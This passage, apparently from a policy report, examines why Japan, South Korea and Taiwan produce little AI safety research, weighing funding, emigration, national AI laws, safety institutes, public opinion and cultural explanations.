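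A university can do that kind of work anywhere, so the location of frontier laboratories probably explains little of Japan's or South Korea's low share in ETO's count. It may explain much more under a narrow definition like Silva's, which covers only highly capable systems. A count of research on loss of control could easily show the United States and Britain far ahead of Germany and Canada as well as Japan.

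### Money

The three economies could have plenty of money for AI but little for AI safety. Governments seldom publish a separate total for safety research, because the money is usually part of larger budgets for AI or cybersecurity. The available figures are therefore a better measure of funding for AI in general than of funding for safety.

Japan doesn't look short of public money on these figures. The ministry's data book shows that Japan's science budget is the largest of any major country relative to the size of its economy. In Draux's analysis, the number of AI research grants in Japan rose from 3,755 in 2012 to 6,465 in 2020, behind only the United States and China. But Draux counts grants, not amounts, so a country that makes many small awards, as Japan does, would look more generous than it is.

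By a rough calculation, Japan could close the gap at little cost. It would have needed about 140 more safety articles a year between 2019 and 2024 to devote the world's average share of effort to safety. Japanese universities spend about ¥2.3 trillion a year on research and produce roughly 50,000 scientific papers, or about ¥46 million for each. At that price, 140 papers would cost some ¥6.5 billion a year, less than 0.2% of the ¥3.7 trillion the government spent on research and development in 2024. The true cost could easily be half or double this, and new researchers take years to train, but Japan could afford it if its funders made safety a priority.

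Private investment is even more lopsided. According to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, and China was second with $12.4 billion. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan must each have received less than China, but so must Canada and Germany. Private investment therefore can't explain why Canada and Germany have a high share of safety research.

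Philanthropy may matter more, because donors can pay for work that has no commercial use and doesn't fit a university department. The best-known large donor in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which is based in San Francisco and was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Such donors tend to fund people they know or people recommended to them, and applicants usually write in English. A researcher in Seoul can apply, but is less likely to hear about grants or to know someone who has one.

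Differences in philanthropic funding would help to explain why Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei have few independent safety organisations, but they explain the paper counts less well. Chinese groups have received hardly any philanthropic money, yet China's output of safety articles has grown very quickly. Public money with a specific purpose, such as Singapore's funding for its Digital Trust Centre, may be a better model for Japan and South Korea.

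### Emigration

If safety researchers from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan moved to California, their work would raise the American total. If emigration explains why these countries publish little, there should be a steady outflow of AI researchers, particularly those interested in safety.

Stanford HAI's figures show a net flow of zero AI authors and inventors for Japan in 2025. South Korea had a net loss of 1.75, Canada 7.1 and India 16.9. These are 12-month averages, so they appear to mean people per month. If so, South Korea had a net loss of about 21 people over the year out of almost 6,000, and Canada about 85 out of 31,000, a similar rate. The data don't include Taiwan.

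The numbers are somewhat suspect for East Asia. They show five times as many AI authors and inventors in Canada as in Japan, although ETO credits Japan with more AI articles. Zeki, the company that supplies the data, identifies people from their papers, datasets and models, and it probably misses many in Japan and South Korea. A net flow also does not show people who left ten years ago and stayed away.

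Even heavy emigration would lower safety's share of a country's AI research only if safety researchers left more often than other AI researchers. South Korea has at most 931 safety articles in ETO's count and would need at least 700 more to match Canada's share. For emigration to explain that gap, more than two-fifths of the research by South Korean safety specialists would have to be happening abroad, while other AI researchers mostly stayed at home. That is a large assumption, though it is possible because so many of the field's jobs are in two cities.

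Japan's difficulty seems to be that too few researchers move in or out, rather than a brain drain. The ministry's data book describes the flow as low in both directions, and the number of researchers who go abroad for a month or more has fallen since 2000. Japan sends about a third as many master's and doctoral students abroad as South Korea does, and a sixth as many as Germany. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026), reviewing its latest five-year science plan, reports that researcher exchanges in 2023 were still below pre-pandemic levels.

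Low pay makes it hard to attract people from abroad. Japanese universities spend about ¥5.9 million a year per researcher on staff costs, compared with ¥9.6 million in South Korea and ¥14.5 million in Germany after adjusting for prices. According to the same data book, Japanese researchers who go abroad tend to publish better-regarded papers than those who stay, though this may be because the best researchers are more likely to get the chance. But researchers may also pick up ideas abroad, in which case Japan might produce more safety research if slightly more of them left and some later returned.

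### Small local communities

A new field needs people who can explain it to newcomers, check each other's ideas and recommend students for jobs. Japan has a few groups that do this. AI Safety Tokyo holds study meetings, and the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) tries to build alignment research in Japan and connect it with work abroad. These groups are small compared with the communities in Berkeley and London, where people can make a career in the field.

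With so few people, gaining or losing one organiser or professor can move a community forward or back by years. If a university group that specialises in safety publishes four papers a year, Japan would need about 35 such groups to close its gap of 140 papers, which is manageable for a country with 138,000 university researchers.

Small communities are partly a result of low output, because a country with few safety researchers has few people to attend meetings. They also matter less under ETO's broad definition of AI safety research. A professor at a Japanese university who studies why an image classifier fails can publish a paper that counts without having heard of ALIGN. Local groups are more likely to affect research on alignment or loss of control, which students seldom encounter in an ordinary computer science course.

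A fair test would track students who join a study group in Tokyo, Seoul or Taipei and classmates with similar grades and interests who don't. If the group members go on to publish safety research more often, the groups make a difference. But if most of them later publish it from California, the local counts would stay low even if the groups were effective.

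## Law, public institutes and public concern as explanations

A small research community can grow quickly when there is demand for its work. Ministries ask scholars how to draft a law, companies ask what the law requires of them, and a worried public may push funders towards safety. Koundouri and colleagues assumed something similar when they predicted more papers from countries where society takes more interest in AI. If Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had little such demand, their technological strength was a poor reason to expect many papers.

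### How a law creates a literature

A new law gives legal scholars topics to research at every stage. While legislators debate a bill, scholars argue about whether the country needs it and compare it with foreign laws. Once it passes, they interpret its vague terms and examine how it fits with existing rules on privacy or product liability. When enforcement begins, they write about decisions by regulators and courts.

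The EU AI Act has gone through most of these stages. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and places duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems. According to Stanford HAI's timeline, the first bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Each step raised new questions, such as who is responsible when a company modifies a model it bought from someone else.

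The Act also prompts papers in countries where it isn't the law, including Kim and colleagues' study from South Korea. *The implications of recent artificial intelligence laws for private law* (Park Shin-wook, 2025) appeared in a Korean law journal, and its keywords include the EU AI Act and the EU's new product liability directive. Korean companies that sell in Europe have to follow these rules, and Korean legislators used the Act as a model.

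Whether a country needs its own AI law to publish a lot is less clear. Two of the four leaders in the Athens count of AI law papers fit the idea. China has had binding rules on particular kinds of AI since 2022. Russia passed a law in 2020 that set up an experimental legal regime for AI in Moscow, and another in 2024 on who is accountable for accidents in such experiments. But the other two leaders, the United States and the United Kingdom, have no comprehensive AI law. In Kim and colleagues' sample, the United Kingdom has about three times as many papers per person as Germany, where the EU AI Act applies.

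Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had no comprehensive AI law for almost the whole period that the Athens study covers. The lack of a law may have lowered their publication counts a little, but it can't be the main explanation, because two countries without such a law are among the leaders.

### The laws of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

All three now have a general AI law, but only South Korea's places detailed duties on companies.

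| | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | May 2025 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
| In force | Fully since September 2025 | 22 January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Main duties | The government writes a national AI plan, and companies should cooperate | Companies label AI content and manage the risks of important systems | The government follows set principles and develops a way to classify risks |
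| Fines | None | Up to 30 million won | None |

Koundouri and colleagues, writing when Japan's AI law was still a bill, describe it as part of a shift towards rules that favour innovation, and quote the government's aim of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The law created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. It lets the government investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and give companies advice, but not fine them. A Japanese company therefore has little reason to pay for a detailed legal analysis of the law.

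Taiwan's AI Basic Act is directed mostly at the government. It sets out principles such as privacy, transparency and accountability, and requires the Ministry of Digital Affairs to develop a framework for classifying risks. Ministries then have to adapt their rules. This could produce much legal research in the next few years, but the law came too late to affect existing counts.

South Korea's AI Basic Act gives lawyers much more to work on. According to the OECD, the National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, combining 19 earlier bills. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Eichen) divides the law's duties into three tracks: transparency, safety requirements for frontier models, and wider duties for "high-impact" systems. High-impact systems include those used in healthcare, transport, nuclear safety and loan decisions (Mok, 2026, *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*). Companies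 must keep such systems under human oversight, have a plan to protect users, and tell people they are dealing with AI.

The Act also reaches foreign companies. Those with global revenue of at least 1 trillion won, Korean AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users in the country have to appoint a local representative. When the law took effect, OpenAI and Google met these criteria, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). (Korean legal scholars usually call it the second such law, after the EU's.)

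The government has so far been lenient with companies. The maximum fine is about $20,000, and the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that the science ministry is generally deferring fines and investigations for at least a year. Mok cites a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups in which 98% had no system in place to comply.

The law's boundaries are still unclear, which could give legal scholars material for many papers. Edaily's *Half a Year of the AI Basic Act* (2026) reported that in July 2026 companies were questioning the criteria for high-impact AI. In November, a lawyer at one of the country's largest firms said in Kim Dong-won's ZDNet Korea article *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?* (2026) that it was uncertain which duties fall on whom. She also said that victims lacked a good procedure for compensation when an AI system acts on its own and causes an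 accident.

Legislators want more rules too. Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *AI Legislation to Put Amending Existing Laws First* that members of the current National Assembly proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. The monthly rate rose from about 3.5 bills to 16. In November 2026 the national AI strategy council decided that ministries should normally amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, with exceptions for fields such as defence, which the Act doesn't cover.

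### Did South Korean legal research grow after the law?

If laws lead to research, South Korea should have published more on AI law in 2025 and 2026. The best yearly figures come from Song and Kim, who calculated the share of papers in Korean journals that were about AI.

| Field | AI share, 2016–2018 | AI share, 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social sciences, including law | about 0.13% | 5.12% | 39-fold |
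| Humanities | about 0.09% | 3.19% | 35-fold |
| Arts and sports | about 0.07% | 6.68% | 95-fold |
| Interdisciplinary studies | about 0.14% | 7.26% | 52-fold |

If Korean journals publish a similar number of social science papers each year, about half of their social science papers on AI since 2002 appeared in 2025, the first year after the National Assembly passed the Act.

But the Act is unlikely to be the main cause. The steep growth began in every field in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. The AI share grew fastest in arts and sports, where researchers had little reason to write about the Act. The figure for social sciences also includes papers on education and business, so it doesn't show whether legal research on AI rose unusually.

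There is better evidence that the Act changed what legal scholars write about. Park Se-young's *A Study on Criminal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) appeared in a special feature on AI legislation two months after the vote. *Legal Challenges Following the Enactment of Korea's Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a constitutional law journal, calls for duties that vary more with the level of risk and for clearer rules on how to explain an AI system's decisions. *Constitutional Review on the Establishment of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* examines how the Act relates to data protection law. Yang's *Significance, Contents, and Limitations of the Korean Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers what the Act means for social welfare, including the use of AI to choose who receives benefits.

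*The Necessity of Enacting AI Legislation and The Challenges in Administrative Law* (2023) and *Vision and Issues of Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) discussed a possible law before the Act passed. *A Systematic Literature Review on Legal Issues Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published nine months before the Act took effect, sorts legal research on AI into nine groups, including constitutional, civil, criminal and administrative law. Some articles about the Act probably come from people who would otherwise have written about AI and the law in general.

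Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing articles on subjects the Act covers, such as high-impact systems, with articles on a subject it mostly leaves to other laws, such as copyright in AI-generated pictures. If both groups grew equally in 2025 and 2026, general interest in AI would explain the growth. If the first group grew much faster, the Act probably caused some of it. The number of articles could rise again once the government starts imposing fines, because scholars would then have decisions to analyse.

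International counts would miss most of this growth, since Korean legal scholars write mainly in Korean. The university record for Park Shin-wook's article, for example, lists only the Korean index under "Indexed". *Regulatory Governance of AI in the Generative AI Era* (Bang, 2026) is an exception. It compares the Korean and EU laws in English, and Bang submitted it six weeks after the Korean Act took effect. Scholars elsewhere in the region are also writing about the Act. *Regulatory Framework, Strategic Implications, and Industrial Impact of South Korea's "Framework Act"* describes the Korean approach as promoting AI first and regulating it afterwards. This article appeared in a Taiwanese law journal and would count towards Taiwan's total if a database listed it.

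### Public institutes

Governments can also create demand by paying their own staff to test AI and study its risks. Japan and South Korea each have an AI safety institute, and Taiwan has an evaluation centre. All three opened between December 2023 and November 2024, so they could have added very little to ETO's counts, which end in 2024.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government laboratory. It started with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The government planned three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology, according to the same newspaper's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The institute's *AISI Career*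 page lists researching new risks, leading safety policy and running experiments among its tasks.

South Korea has 6 people who test AI models, compared with 200 in the United Kingdom and 34 in the United States, according to Edaily's *AI Safety Evaluators* (2026). The South Korean institute also has less money and computing power than its British, American and Japanese counterparts.

South Korea has about as many evaluators per person as the United States, roughly one for every 10 million people. The United States publishes the most safety papers of any country despite having a small institute, which suggests that the size of a government institute has little effect on a country's total. Even if each of the six Korean evaluators wrote two papers a year, they would produce only 12, while South Korea would have needed about 90 more safety articles a year from 2019 to 2024 to match the world's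 average share of effort on safety.

The budget is a better sign of how much research the government wants. For 2027, the science ministry planned to spend 27.4 billion won (about $19 million) on AI safety and trust, according to Edaily's *Only Pressing the AI Accelerator?* (2026). That is about 0.3% of the ministry's total budget. The ministry planned to spend 224 times as much on AI performance and infrastructure, according to Park Jong-jin's *AI Breaches and Hacking Continue* (2026). Lee Ju-hee, a member of the governing party, criticised the gap in the National Assembly, and the ministry promised to announce safety measures in December 2026.

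These figures suggest that the South Korean government wants capable AI much more than research on AI's risks. It may also want testing and advice more than papers. Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, said the institute would use a sharp increase in funding in 2026 to expand testing (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). In an interview with Kim Dong-won, *AI Risks Are Only Beginning* (2026), Kim Myung-joo stressed protection that ordinary people would notice, including somewhere to discuss new worries about AI.

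Some of the work results in standards. ETRI spent more than five years leading the development of ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international technical specification for testing AI systems. A company may find such a standard more useful than a dozen papers, but paper counts don't include it.

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. Its best-known publications are practical guides, including one on evaluating AI safety and one on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, which the Ministry of Digital Affairs opened in December 2023, tests language models and develops evaluation methods. Both institutions seem to produce mainly guidance and test results.

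#### Japan's diplomacy

Japan's low output isn't a sign that its government ignores AI governance. It has endorsed every major international initiative on the subject since 2019, including the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the declarations of the AI safety summits. In 2023 it also used its presidency of the G7 to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. (The *Global Index for AI Safety* credits Japan with at most eight of the ten initiatives on its own list.)

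Diplomacy of this kind depends on officials and a small number of expert advisers, who mostly write drafts, guidelines and committee reports. A country can therefore influence negotiations while publishing few papers. Singapore is active in diplomacy and also publishes many papers, but an international commitment does not by itself give university researchers in Japan grants, data or deadlines.

### Public concern

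The Athens team's argument lacked a measure of interest that was independent of papers, which opinion polls can provide. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, 50% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was about 40% in the United Kingdom, about 30% in Japan and 16% in South Korea, the lowest of the 25 countries. The survey didn't include Taiwan.

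These results only partly match the paper counts. The United States and the United Kingdom publish far more AI safety research per person than Japan, and devote a larger share of their AI research to it than South Korea does. But Italians are as concerned as Americans, and Italy publishes only half as many safety articles per person as the United States. If concern led directly to research, Italy should be much closer to the top.

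Most South Koreans chose the answer "equally concerned and excited", which someone with both serious fears and high hopes would choose, so the South Korean figure also doesn't mean that 84% of people are unworried. To compare countries' demand for safety research, it would be better to ask how worried people are than whether they are more worried than excited.

In surveys by the polling company Ipsos, Japan has regularly been among the countries where the fewest people say AI products make them nervous, while the United States and the United Kingdom have been among those where the most people do. Japanese respondents are also among the least likely to say they understand AI well. Some of them may be calm because they haven't thought much about AI, and their answers could change as they use it more.

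It isn't clear how public opinion would affect what researchers study. Computer scientists choose topics that will interest reviewers, funders and students, most of whom follow the field more closely than the news. The influence could also run the other way, since well-known researchers who warn about AI make the public more worried. Polls from a single year can't show which came first, but a study that followed countries over time could check whether concern rises before or after the number of safety papers does.

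South Korean politicians take an interest in AI even though voters seem relatively relaxed about it. Many of their 477 AI bills promote the industry, so the total doesn't show how worried they are. The strategy council has set up a task force on superintelligence, which is due to propose ten additions to the national AI plan by June 2027. If the task force asks universities for help, it could create demand for research on advanced AI without any change in public opinion.

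### Friendly robots and other cultural explanations

A popular explanation for Japan's low output is that people there see machines as friends. Japanese children grew up with stories about helpful robots such as Astro Boy and Doraemon, while Western audiences had Frankenstein's monster and the Terminator. Some writers also argue that the line between people and machines matters less in Japan because natural objects can have spirits in Shinto. Researchers who find intelligent machines less threatening might then see less need to study how to control them.

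The idea is reasonable, and the low level of nervousness in surveys fits it. There are several objections, though:

- A researcher can study why a medical system makes mistakes, which ETO counts as AI safety, without being afraid of robots.
- Japan's yearly output of safety articles more than doubled in five years. Stories and religious traditions don't change that quickly.
- South Korea and Taiwan have different religious histories from Japan. An explanation based on Shinto doesn't apply to them.
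- Japanese fiction has plenty of dangerous machines too, and many Japanese people have seen *The Terminator*.

A second cultural claim is that officials and companies in Japan prefer to settle problems through guidelines and consultation, without public conflict. This would mean fewer court cases and so fewer articles about them. This claim is more promising than the first because it explains low output on AI law specifically, and because the new Japanese law, which has no fines, is an example of the approach. But it may simply describe how Japanese institutions work, and doesn't need a claim about national character.

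Researchers could test both ideas by asking AI scientists in several countries the same questions about risk, then checking whether the answers predict what they publish after accounting for field and funding. They could also follow Japanese scientists who move to Canada. These scientists' share of safety papers should move towards the Canadian average if laws, funders and colleagues matter more than culture, and stay low if culture matters most. People who emigrate aren't typical, so the comparison should include Japanese scientists who planned to leave but stayed.

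### How well the explanations fit each country

| Explanation | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little legal demand | Plausible for AI law | Plausible before 2025, but much less so now | Poor fit |
| Small or late institutes | Too late to matter before 2024 | Too late to matter before 2025 | Too late to matter before 2024 |
| Low public concern | Fits the polls | Fits the polls best | Missing from Pew's survey |
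| Attitudes to robots | Possible but untested | Little support | Little support |

Japan fits the legal-demand explanation best. Its governance output is low, it relied on guidelines for years, and its new law leaves little to debate because it imposes few duties on companies. Taiwan doesn't fit, because in Kim and colleagues' small sample it had more governance papers per person than the United States more than a year before it had an AI law. South Korea's law now creates strong demand for research, so the country's low count of international papers should start to rise if scholars publish more of their work in English.

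Law, public institutes and public concern don't explain the low share of technical safety research in Japan and South Korea very well. Canada and the United States also had no general law requiring such research, and most of the work came from universities before any government had a safety institute. Low public concern is the only demand-side explanation that could apply to technical research in both Japan and South Korea, but concern and output are only loosely connected, as Italy shows.
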